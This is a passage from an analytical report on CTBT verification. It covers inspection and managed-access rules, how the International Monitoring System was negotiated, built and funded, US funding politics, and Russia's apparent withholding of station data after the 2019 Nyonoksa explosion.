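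#### What the inspected state can protect

Throughout the inspection, the host can use managed access, a set of rules for protecting secrets unrelated to nuclear testing. It can cover equipment and restrict an instrument to indicating whether relevant types of radiation are present, which reveals much less than a full measurement. It can also keep photographs that show unrelated sensitive sites. Inspectors must analyse samples on the spot where possible, and can send them abroad only if they show that the necessary analysis cannot be done there.

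The host may also declare restricted-access sites. Each can cover up to four square kilometres, and together they can cover up to 50 square kilometres, or 5 percent of the largest possible inspection area. The sites must be at least 20 metres apart. Inspectors may place instruments up to the boundary and observe any open ground inside. If the inspectors show that they need to enter to complete their task, the host must let some of them in for specific work, on terms that the two sides negotiate.

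The host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and it may not use managed access to hide a violation, but it has the final decision on access. Israel did not get the right to exclude a site like Dimona from an inspection at the start, but this final decision offers much of the same protection. A government could keep inspectors out of an important building, though it would then have to offer other evidence, and the inspection report would describe the access it had refused.

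#### The report and the penalties

The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft of the final report. The Director-General then sends the report to every state party. The report contains the team's factual findings, and any inspector who disagrees can attach a different observation. The Council, not the inspection team, considers whether the state broke the treaty, and it can refer the case to the full conference of states parties or, if the case is urgent, to the United Nations.

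The Council also considers whether the requesting state abused its rights. If it rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make that state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend the state's right to request inspections or serve on the Council for a time. These penalties do not apply just because an inspection finds nothing, since a state with an honest suspicion might then be afraid to request one.

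### The quieter agreement on sensors

The same delegations found it easier to agree on the sensors. Johnson considers the sensor talks the most multilateral part of the negotiations. The Group of Scientific Experts had been studying seismic monitoring since 1976, so scientists from many countries already knew the subject and one another. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had been in the group from the beginning, led much of the technical work. He set out the costs and consequences of each option so that delegations with few experts could follow the choices.

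The scientists considered seven technologies and designed their main options around detecting a one-kiloton explosion. Some delegations worried that this figure would become unofficial permission to test below it. Marshall replied that it was only a basis for designing an affordable network, which would in practice detect many smaller explosions. The negotiators eventually chose the four technologies that the network uses today.

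China, with Pakistan's support, also wanted satellites and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. This followed from China's objection to national technical means, since an international system would make any useful satellite evidence available to everyone. Most delegations thought dedicated satellites too expensive, and they doubted that the ground sensors could reliably tell an explosion from lightning. The treaty leaves both out but allows states to consider adding them later.

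China alone opposed equipping stations to detect radioactive noble gases, such as xenon, which can leak from underground explosions. It said the equipment would add greatly to the cost and be useful only close to a nuclear test. Yet it was willing to let inspectors check for the same gases on site. In the final bargaining it accepted gas detectors at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations.

The location of some stations caused a dispute much more like the one over inspections. In January 1996, when the design seemed almost finished, Russia demanded four more seismic and radionuclide stations near the other nuclear powers' main test sites. It argued that its own site at Novaya Zemlya was already watched more closely than the American site in Nevada. China objected strongly to closer monitoring of its site at Lop Nor. Negotiators settled the dispute by moving one planned station from California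 to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. The second move improved coverage of Lop Nor without requiring China's explicit consent. Remote sensors were easier to accept partly because negotiators could sometimes place them outside the country that objected.

Governments also argued about what they would receive from the network. The United States wanted the International Data Centre to process the recordings only enough to list detected events, leaving each government to interpret them. Many states lacked the experts and computers to do that and feared they would have no real part in judging a suspicious event. Germany sided with them, and in May 1996 the United States accepted a compromise under which the centre would filter events by agreed criteria and help states with the analysis. These states were bargaining for information they could use, which fits the practical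 explanation for the network's success.

### What the concessions bought

The August deal may have secured China's signature. Sha had said that China could not sign without it, and China signed in September 1996. But China had already stopped testing and dropped its demand for a right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions. Other governments took its moratorium as a sign that it meant to join the treaty from the beginning. Since the United States gave way, nobody can know whether China would have refused to sign over four votes. The concession did not secure China's ratification.

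Other states that had wanted stricter limits on inspections also got part of what they asked for, with mixed results. Israel and Iran signed within the first week, but neither has ratified. Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory. Pakistan voted for the treaty at the United Nations but said it would not sign until regional conditions allowed, and better inspection rules could not have changed those conditions.

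India refused because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed timetable, and because it objected to a treaty that could not enter into force without its ratification. Inspections had little to do with its refusal, but the deal with China made matters worse, because India had been told that the text was closed to its proposals. India had already declared that it would not sign, however, so keeping the simple majority would probably not have changed its mind.

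The bargaining also helps to separate the legal reason inspections have not been used from the fear of intrusion. That fear produced the 30-vote rule and the protections of managed access. But weaker objections would not necessarily have allowed inspections to begin before the treaty entered into force, because even the red-light rule that Washington preferred needed a working Council and a binding treaty.

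## How the monitoring network was built without a treaty in force

The sensors did not need a Council or a binding treaty. When the treaty opened for signature in 1996, scientists from dozens of countries had spent 20 years working out how to share seismic data, and a prototype data centre was running near Washington.

### Trials before a treaty

In *The GSE Story*, Rodolfo Console (2025) traces the network to a July 1973 meeting of seismologists in Geneva, which he attended for Italy. Experts had met there occasionally since 1958 to advise diplomats on underground tests. Two young researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments.

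The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to design a system of stations, mostly existing or already planned, with links to carry the data and centres to analyse them. The early members came from both sides of the Cold War, as well as from India and Pakistan, which have still not signed the treaty, and Egypt, which has not ratified it.

The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II was the full recording, which a station would send only on request. In the first trials, in 1978, analysts at each station read the seismograms by eye, and their countries sent the results by telex over the world weather service's network.

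Three large trials followed:

- In 1984, 37 countries exchanged Level I measurements.
- In 1991, they added full recordings, about three megabytes a day. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed the data in parallel.
- In January 1995, the group began running a continuous system with a single prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. Sixty countries took part, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement*.

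The Arlington centre ran until February 2000. It started with seismic data, later added the other three technologies, and eventually collected data from more than 200 facilities. Its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, and Console reports that they markedly improved the earthquake catalogues of the US Geological Survey and the International Seismological Centre.

The trials of 1984 and 1991 took place years before treaty negotiations began, so governments did not need a binding agreement, or even the prospect of one, to share seismic data. But the trials mainly recorded natural earthquakes, and participation was voluntary. They therefore do not show whether states accept sensors because the sensors expose little or because states value the data.

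### What the 1996 resolution allowed

On 19 November 1996, the states that had signed the treaty met in New York and adopted a resolution creating the Preparatory Commission. According to the Acronym Institute, they had been negotiating the resolution since January, while the treaty was still under discussion.

Signatories must pay a share of the Preparatory Commission's costs even if they never ratify the treaty. The CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) makes the Commission an international organisation in its own right, with power to hire staff and make agreements with governments. The Commission tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide matters of substance, so no single state has a veto.

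The resolution authorised the Commission to build the stations and the data centre and to operate them "provisionally as necessary" until they were formally commissioned. It also made the Commission responsible for the trial already running from Arlington, so that data would keep flowing during the move to Vienna.

The Commission may only prepare for inspections. It can draft a manual, list, buy and test equipment, and train inspectors. It cannot set up the Executive Council. Under the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), the Conference of the States Parties must elect the Council, and the Conference first meets after the treaty enters into force.

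A provisional council could not have guaranteed access for inspectors, because states that have only signed the treaty have not yet accepted a duty to admit them. A monitoring station needs the consent of one government, which can give it at any time. But an inspection is most valuable when the suspected government would prefer to refuse, and only a binding obligation can require that government to accept it.

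Under the resolution, the Commission drafts procedures for formal consultation to be used after entry into force, much as it does for inspections. Answering another government's questions is hardly intrusive, so this delay supports the legal explanation. The support is weak, though, because governments can already question one another through ordinary diplomacy and had little need for formal consultation to start early.

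More than 100 states attended the Commission's first session in November 1996. They were supposed to approve a four-month work programme and up to $4 million, but adjourned without making any substantive decisions. By the time they resumed in March 1997, 142 states had signed the treaty (CTBTO 1997). The secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. Dahlman chaired Working Group B, the Commission's technical body, and many other members of the Group of Scientific Experts joined the secretariat or national delegations.

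### The four technologies

Seismic stations pick up the waves from an explosion at different times, and analysts use the differences to calculate where and when it happened. Some stations are arrays of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Combining their recordings reduces background noise and shows which direction the wave came from. The 50 primary stations send data continuously, while the 120 auxiliary stations send recordings when the data centre requests them, usually to locate an event more precisely.

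**Hydroacoustic stations** can cover the world's oceans from only 11 sites, because a deep layer of water can channel sound for thousands of kilometres. Six use hydrophones, underwater microphones connected to the shore by cable. The other five, known as T-phase stations, use seismometers on islands to record the ground vibrations that an underwater sound wave produces when it hits the coast.

Infrasound stations measure tiny changes in air pressure. Each of the 60 stations has several sensors some distance apart, so analysts can work out the direction of the source. The stations can detect explosions in the atmosphere and some shallow underground ones, as well as volcanic eruptions and exploding meteors.

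**Radionuclide stations** pump air through a filter and measure the gamma rays that the trapped particles emit. The energies of the gamma rays identify the radioactive substances. The stations chosen for noble gas detection also separate xenon from the air, because xenon hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through rock that traps particles. Sixteen laboratories reanalyse samples from the stations.

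The first three technologies can locate an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Radioactive material can supply that proof, but the wind has to carry it to a station first, and a well-contained explosion may release none. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon. The European Union has paid for studies of this background xenon since 2008, and in 2025 the Commission was running three transportable xenon detectors in Japan for them, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

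### From a station to a government

The CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) recommended that stations attach a digital signature to all their data, so that the data centre in Vienna could check that nobody had altered them on the way. A signature cannot show whether somebody interfered with the sensor itself, so the technical experts also wanted the centre to check that data from the same region were consistent.

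The data travel to Vienna in near real time by satellite, mobile, internet or land connections. In 2025 these links were available 96.6 percent of the time, below the target of 99.5 percent. The shortfall was mainly due to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6 percent.

In Vienna, computers pick out signals from the background noise. They then group signals that probably came from the same event and estimate its place, depth and size. Analysts check the results, correct mistakes and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2025 Working Group B approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to produce the list that analysts start from. It uses Bayesian statistics to find the events most likely to have produced the signals across the whole network.

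If a radionuclide station later finds xenon or suspicious particles, analysts can use weather data to calculate where the air came from and compare that area with the location of the shock.

The data centre then makes the recordings and bulletins available to governments, most of which receive them through a national data centre. Staff there can examine the original recordings, add data from their own country's stations and advise their government, which has to decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

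By mid-2025, about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states had access to the data, according to the CTBTO. The other 34 signatories had no access, and some of the 153 made little use of it. Since 2022 the secretariat has run a campaign to increase access and use, and 17 states have opened or reopened national data centres with its help.

### Nearly three decades of building

Working Group B planned site surveys for 55 stations in 1997. To save money, it started with existing stations that needed only an upgrade and put off new ones in remote places. A typical survey for a seismic station cost about $100,000, but the estimate for a hydroacoustic site on the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, was $400,000.

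A station counts as installed when its equipment is in place and testing can begin. The Commission certifies it once it meets the technical requirements and performs well enough in operation. After a major repair or equipment change, the Commission has to check the station again.

By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified 293 of the 321 stations, or 91 percent:

| Type | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Average data availability, 2024 |
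|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |
| Xenon systems at radionuclide stations | 40 | 26 | 87.3% |

The availability figures cover only certified stations. If the five missing primary seismic stations were counted as sending no data, the average for that network would fall from about 88 to 79 percent. The hydroacoustic network is the only complete one, but it has so few stations that each accounts for 9 percent of the total. One of them, at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, needs a new section of undersea cable, which only a specialised ship can install.

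Eight more stations were installed but not yet certified, and two were under construction. The Commission was negotiating initial contracts for another five, and work on the remaining 13 had not started, in several cases for political reasons. In 2025 the Commission certified only one station, an infrasound station in China.

The data centre was ready for use much sooner than the full network. Engineers transferred the Arlington software to Vienna in stages and finished in early 2002, about five years after the secretariat opened. But the centre is still formally incomplete, because the 1997 plan had seven phases and in 2025 the Commission was still drafting the acceptance plan for the sixth.

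#### Agreements with host countries

The Commission negotiates a separate facility agreement with each host country to set the rules for maintaining and upgrading stations. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed one, and 42 of the agreements were in force. The customs exemptions in these agreements matter because border delays can keep a broken station offline, and the secretariat sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025.

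A host with one of these agreements in force has made binding promises about its stations, even though the test ban does not yet bind it. But 39 hosts have still not signed one, and the Commission could not have built so much of the network if it had waited for an agreement with every host.

### The cost and who pays it

Between 1997 and 2025, the Commission's budgets totaled about $3.15 billion. Around 80 percent went to verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. The 2025 budget was $139.31 million, counting one euro as one dollar. The signatories share the cost according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget.

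In 1997 Working Group B estimated that the whole verification system needed another $130–140 million of investment. Spending on the stations alone has since reached about four times that amount, though the total includes 28 years of inflation and the replacement of worn-out equipment. The group's estimate of annual costs, $80–90 million for operations and verification staff, was more accurate. American prices have roughly doubled since then, so the 2025 budget is no higher than that estimate in real terms, even though it also covers administration and diplomacy.

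The auxiliary seismic stations are funded differently. Under the treaty, the host country pays to operate, maintain and secure them, while the Commission pays to authenticate the data and send them to Vienna. States could not agree in 1997 whether the Commission should spend anything else on these stations.

Leaving the costs to the host country works best where the station belongs to a national earthquake network that already has a maintenance programme. Many developing countries have no such network, and their stations are more likely to stop operating. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay for repairs. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025, and the secretariat also worked to stabilise stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka.

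### What members get from the network

The clearest civil benefit is tsunami warning. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements under which their warning centres receive data in near real time, which helps them issue faster and more precise alerts. Cuba and Peru were the latest to sign.

The radionuclide stations can track material from a nuclear accident as well as from a test. The Commission takes part in a joint emergency plan with other international organisations, and its weather models can help predict where a radioactive release will spread. Scientists also use the network's data to study earthquakes, climate change, the timing of monsoon rains and whale behaviour, according to Mayhew and Höfter. But only 60 outside researchers, in 13 countries, had free access under research contracts at the end of 2025.

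Since 1999 the Commission has trained more than 12,700 station operators and national data centre staff. It also gives computers and software to countries that could not otherwise analyse the data. In 2025 it installed this equipment in ten countries, including Jamaica, Lebanon and Yemen.

These benefits give governments a reason to keep the network running, but they do less to explain why governments agreed to build it. The Commission began supplying tsunami centres only after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004, when construction was well under way. If every government had joined mainly for the data, 34 signatories would not have been without access nearly 30 years later. Practical benefits probably best explain the support of states with their own earthquake or tsunami services, or with a strong interest in foreign nuclear tests. Signing required little of many other states, and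 they received the benefits later, if at all.

### Old equipment and a frozen budget

Using existing stations helped the network start quickly, but it left the Commission with old equipment. Mayhew and Höfter report that some older facilities no longer meet current technical standards. The secretariat has kept major equipment running beyond its planned life to postpone the cost of replacing it, and now warns that this cannot continue.

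In 2025 the Commission worked on 62 projects to replace or rebuild equipment at certified stations and xenon systems, and completed 13 of them. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. Working Group B is planning the network's technical needs as far ahead as 2048.

The Commission's budget has traditionally risen with inflation, but the member states adopted a budget for 2026–27 with no increase. The total for 2026 is again $139.31 million. If prices rise by 3 percent in a year, the budget loses about $4 million in purchasing power.

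Members are also paying less of what they owe. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected about 84 percent of the year's contributions, down from about 94 percent a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. To cover part of the gap between the budget and the network's needs, members let the Commission keep $12.4 million that they could have taken back from a $26.1 million surplus for 2022–23. They assigned $9.9 million of that $12.4 million to maintaining the stations.

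## The United States pays for sensors but not for inspections

The United States pays about 22 percent of the Commission's budget, more than any other state, although it has never ratified the treaty. In August 2001 it stopped funding and taking part in inspection work but kept contributing to the sensors. This is the closest the treaty's history comes to a direct comparison of the two verification tools, because one government was choosing between them.

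### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "scarcely more than a sham" as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). Democrats pressed for a debate, and on 30 September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, proposed one followed by a vote.

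After three days of hearings, the treaty was clearly going to fall far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Many senators on both sides wanted to postpone the vote, but the Senate had scheduled it by unanimous consent and several members refused to delay it. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one voted "present".

Verification was one of the two main disputes. The Clinton administration presented the monitoring network as an important safeguard. Opponents replied that sensors could not detect the smallest nuclear explosions, and that the treaty did not define a nuclear test, which might let Russia treat very small explosions as lawful. The other dispute was over the opponents' argument that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons. The vote was on the treaty as a whole, so it does not show which objection mattered more.

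Later events suggest that better monitoring alone would not have been enough to win ratification. In July 2002 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that verification was better than generally supposed, and that rivals could not make significant progress with tests too small to detect. President George W. Bush's administration still opposed ratification. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice explained in 2007 that the United States might discover a fault in a warhead that it could not diagnose or repair without a test.

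### The decision of August 2001

The Bush administration at first asked Congress for $20 million, the full American share of the Commission's 2002 budget. It then reviewed its policy on the treaty. On 21 August 2001, Pierce Corden, an American representative in Vienna, told the Commission that, as a result, the United States would help pay for the monitoring network but would neither fund nor join other activities, notably those related to inspections.

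The sum at stake was small. According to Bleek's *White House to Partially Fund Test Ban Implementing Body*, a State Department analysis found that everything outside the monitoring system made up almost 4.5 percent of the Commission's budget, or about $900,000 of the $20 million. For 2003 the administration requested $18.2 million for the sensors and nothing for the rest, which was mostly inspection work. One foreign official guessed that the United States wanted to show it was not fully committed to the treaty while keeping the benefits of the monitoring network.

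The administration had also looked into leaving the treaty. In June 2001 State Department lawyers advised John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, that only a Senate vote could return the treaty to the president. The administration decided not to ask for one, so the United States remained a signatory and kept its access to the data.

The announcement surprised diplomats in Vienna, and some governments asked Washington to reconsider. On 27 August the Russian foreign ministry said the international community believed the move "does not correspond to the obligations assumed upon signing the Treaty". Russia's objection was reasonable, because the 1996 resolution made each signatory responsible for a share of the Commission's total costs. If every member paid only for the activities it liked, the Commission could not carry out a common programme.

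### Why inspections lost their funding

Before the decision, some officials thought the United States had no obligation to pay for a treaty it did not intend to ratify. Others argued that it could benefit from both the monitoring and the inspection provisions even without ratifying. Bleek describes the policy as a compromise between the two positions.

The Arms Control Association's *Bush Requests Funds for CTBT Monitoring* reports the official reasoning. The Bush administration did not want the treaty to enter into force, so it saw no reason to prepare for inspections that could take place only afterwards. It paid for the sensors because they already helped detect foreign tests.

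Fear of foreign inspectors at American sites does not appear in the reported debate or the official explanation. Five years earlier, the United States had wanted inspections to start faster and with less political approval than China, Russia or Israel did. The new administration's opposition to the treaty is a simpler explanation for not paying for inspections, though it might have been more worried about intrusion than the old administration was.

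The United States also opposed the treaty where inspections were not at issue. In November 2001 it stayed away from a conference on bringing the treaty into force. That month it was also the only state to vote against putting the treaty on the General Assembly's agenda, in a vote of 140 to 1. Its representative explained that the United States did not support the treaty, as Kimball recounts in *CTBT Rogue State?* (2001).

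The administration could still have opposed entry into force partly because it disliked inspections, since other governments could ask to inspect the Nevada test site only once the treaty was in force. But its public argument was about its freedom to test. In a statement on a defence bill, it said that ratifying would "tie the hands of a future administration" that might need to test an ageing weapon.

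The decision is therefore weaker evidence about intrusiveness than it first appears. A fair comparison would require both tools to be available, but in 2001 only the sensors were supplying information. Inspections could not begin until the treaty entered into force, which the administration hoped to avoid. A government with no objection to inspectors could have made the same choice. The episode fits the legal and practical explanations together, because under the treaty's rules inspections offered nothing to a state that did not want the treaty.

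### Falling behind on the sensors

The administration did not always pay for the sensors in full either. For fiscal year 2006, it requested and Congress approved $14.4 million of the $22 million American share, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Funding for CTBTO Lags*. About a third of the share went unpaid, although the activities the United States had refused to support made up only about 5 percent of the budget. Congress kept the same amount for 2007, when the share rose to $23 million.

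The United States lost its vote in the Commission in May 2007, when it owed $38 million in contributions going back to 2002 (The Washington Times, 2007). A diplomat in Vienna had expected this to happen in 2008 or 2009. The refusal to fund inspections withheld five percent of the American share, or roughly $1 million a year, so it can explain only a small part of the debt. Some of the $38 million may have been the current year's bill, but the low request for 2006 shows that the administration was underfunding the sensors too.

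The Commission warned that it could not finish the network without the money, and its officials worried that other states would copy the United States. The network had detected North Korea's first nuclear test only seven months earlier. The United States valued the data, but evidently not enough to pay for all of it. Losing its vote might not matter much to a government that mainly wanted the data.

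### Back to inspections, and new limits from Congress

The United States rejoined the inspection work after Barack Obama became president in 2009. Inspections were no less intrusive than before, but the new administration wanted the treaty to enter into force. American support for inspections rose and fell with support for the treaty, as one would expect if intrusion had little to do with the 2001 decision. But Obama was also friendlier to international organisations in general, so the change of policy does not prove this.

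Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". His officials decided not to ask for a vote until they had the necessary 67 senators, but never got them. They did increase American support for the Commission. In 2011 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, said the United States was providing $34.4 million beyond its regular contribution, which was more than a year's dues.

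In September 2016 the Obama administration sought a United Nations Security Council resolution in support of the treaty. Senator Marco Rubio and 32 other Republican senators wrote to Obama to oppose it. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, reports that they threatened to cut off funding for the monitoring network.

They also objected to the legal effect of signing. Under a widely accepted rule of international law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it, unless the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The Obama administration believed this rule obliged the United States not to test. Critics replied that a president could not bind the country to a treaty the Senate had rejected. Any arrangement that starts before ratification could draw the same complaint, because legislators may see the early steps as a way to bypass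 them.

In February 2017 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson introduced a bill to restrict funding for the Commission but spare the monitoring network. Bush had made a similar distinction in 2001. Kimball argued in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Support for the CTBTO Enhances U.S. and Global Security* (2017) that the distinction would not work in practice, because many of the Commission's staff and services support the stations directly or indirectly. For example, the data centre in Vienna processes the stations' recordings. Kimball also feared that other states would respond by cutting their own payments or withholding data.

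The spending law for that year nonetheless provided the full $32 million Obama had requested. But the idea of paying only for sensors persisted. The Hudson Institute's *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, praises members of Congress who insisted that American money go to the network and not to overheads in Vienna. It also complains that the United States pays twice, because the Pentagon maintains the American stations while American dues help maintain other countries' stations.

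### The position in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A year later the country had not carried out a nuclear explosion. The government requested $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in 2027, $7 billion more than the year before, but the request has no separate item for testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

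The Pentagon was still investing in the American part of the monitoring network. Its plans for 2026 included bringing a 32nd station into operation, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal spending. The United States is also listed among the 13 countries that made voluntary contributions to the Commission in 2025.

The United States was not among the 104 states that had paid their regular 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The Commission collected about 84 percent of the year's dues, so the United States, which owed about 22 percent, must have paid part of its share. It had not paid its 2026 dues in full by late August, though it still had four months to do so.

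The governments that contribute most to inspections also strongly support the treaty. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the European Union and its members are among the largest funders of inspection technology, and that in August 2026 the EU again called for ratification "without any preconditions or further delay." The American role is less clear. About 250 experts joined the inspection exercise that began in Namibia in October 2026, but Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) does not give their nationalities.

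### Does early monitoring remove the reason to ratify?

Spring and Dodge (2013), in *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, pointed out that the network was being built without US ratification, although the treaty's supporters had warned that it would not be. By then, 274 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories had been certified, and the United States was receiving the data. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, they recommended that the United States keep supporting the network but not treat it as enough to verify the ban.

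A government that hasn't ratified the treaty already has the sensor data, and most other states have already stopped testing. Ratifying would therefore gain it only a binding ban and the right to request inspections, in return for giving up its own right to test. Spring and Dodge thought inspections would add little, because a cheating state could lobby the Executive Council to block or delay them. They exaggerated the difficulty by saying that approval required a two-thirds majority, which China originally demanded but the final treaty did not adopt.

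There is little evidence for this argument, though it is plausible. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when the Vienna data centre was still taking over from the prototype near Washington, so a finished network cannot explain that decision. The Senate has not voted again, so nobody knows whether free access to the data has changed any senator's mind. Indonesia, which hosts several stations and whose ratification the treaty requires to enter into force, ratified in 2012 despite having free access to the data.

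The Commission could have kept the incentive by giving data only to states that had ratified. In 2001 diplomats in Vienna were reviewing whether the remaining signatories should keep their access. But excluding them would have given the United States much less reason to pay its dues or run its stations, and the whole network would have suffered.

In the Rubio letter, senators argued that the United States did not need the international network because its own monitoring was better. Krepon replied that American monitoring was better but also secret. Governments rarely publish such data because doing so could reveal what their equipment can detect. If the United States accuses a state using secret evidence, other states can only take Washington's word for it. Every member can examine the network's recordings, so a suspected state would find them much harder to dismiss.

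This is a good reason to pay for the network, but the United States can have that benefit without ratifying. The case for ratification depends more on Krepon's other point, that shared data could lead to an inspection, but only once the treaty is in force. The critics who worry most about very small Russian and Chinese tests therefore oppose the one tool designed to investigate them on the ground. Shared data are also less persuasive when the signals are weak. In 2026, the United States accused China of a small test six years earlier. The network's recordings were inconclusive and there was no way to send inspectors, as Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said at a briefing that October.

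## States that host stations and hold back data

Other governments can examine the network's recordings only if the host countries send them. The treaty will require hosts to send data once it enters into force, but until then doing so is voluntary. Russia, China and Iran have all held data back at some point. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty and have no working stations in the network.

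### Russia and the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Rosatom said only that the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm this, according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019).

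One seismic and three infrasound stations in the network recorded the explosion, although it was not a nuclear test. Any radioactive material would take longer than the seismic and sound waves to reach a station. Russia had seven radionuclide stations that might have identified the material, but by 13 August only two of them were still sending data to Vienna.

The CTBTO published a simulation of where the wind would carry the radioactive plume. The arrival times below come from the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*:

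| Silent station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Sending again by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | No |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15–18 August | Yes |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | None given | Yes |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another. The calculation does not rule out a fault in shared equipment, which could have taken several stations offline at once.

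The dates are evidence against a shared fault, because the stations did not all stop sending data together, and the three that the plume should have reached earliest each stopped on the day it was expected or the day before. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that the pattern could mean someone had deliberately switched the stations off. The match is imperfect, because Peleduy is not on the simulated route, and Norilsk, which the plume might have reached from 15 August, was not among the stations reported silent. Deliberate withholding is still the most likely explanation.

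Kimball thought Russia wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Pollack also considers a simpler motive, that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home. But Russia's weather service soon published four of the isotopes it had detected in Severodvinsk, a nearby city. These isotopes proved that nuclear fission had taken place but revealed little about the engine. If one policy lay behind both withholding the station data and publishing the isotopes, protecting the design explains it better than avoiding embarrassment.

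Both motives concern something the treaty does not ban. Tracking nuclear accidents is one of the network's civil benefits, but in this case Russia had the most reason to withhold the data that would have been useful to its neighbours.

#### "Entirely voluntary"

On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said handing over the data was "entirely voluntary for any country" and that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing data was "not binding" (Finnegan 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*).

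Russia had ratified the treaty in 2000, and its facility agreement with the Commission had been in force since December 2006, according to the CTBTO. Neither Russia nor the Commission treated these commitments as a duty to transmit data.

A binding duty might not have been enough either. Russia is a party to a 1986 convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked about Nyonoksa, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not a peaceful one.

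Some of the missing data did arrive. On 20 August Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling" data, or sending the recordings from the period when they were silent. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Zerbo praised the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation". His announcement did not mention the recordings from Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, the three stations that the plume had probably already reached. Backfilling doesn't show why the stations stopped, because an operator could send stored recordings late after either a broken connection or an order to wait.

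#### After the withdrawal of ratification

Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but said it would keep its stations running. The following month, the CTBTO announced that the last of Russia's 32 stations, at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk in the far east, was sending data (Kuramitsu 2024, *Russia Completes Last IMS Station*). The CTBTO had worked on the station for 13 years with a monitoring service of the Russian defence ministry. In 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators in Dubna and was replacing or renovating equipment at older stations at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino.

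Russia withheld data before it revoked its ratification of the treaty and kept running its stations afterward, so ratification is a poor guide to whether a country will send data on a given day.

### How other stations fill a gap

Shock waves from a large enough event reach stations in many countries. Losing one station makes the location estimate less precise, but it seldom hides the event. The loss matters more for weak events, which only the nearest stations may record.

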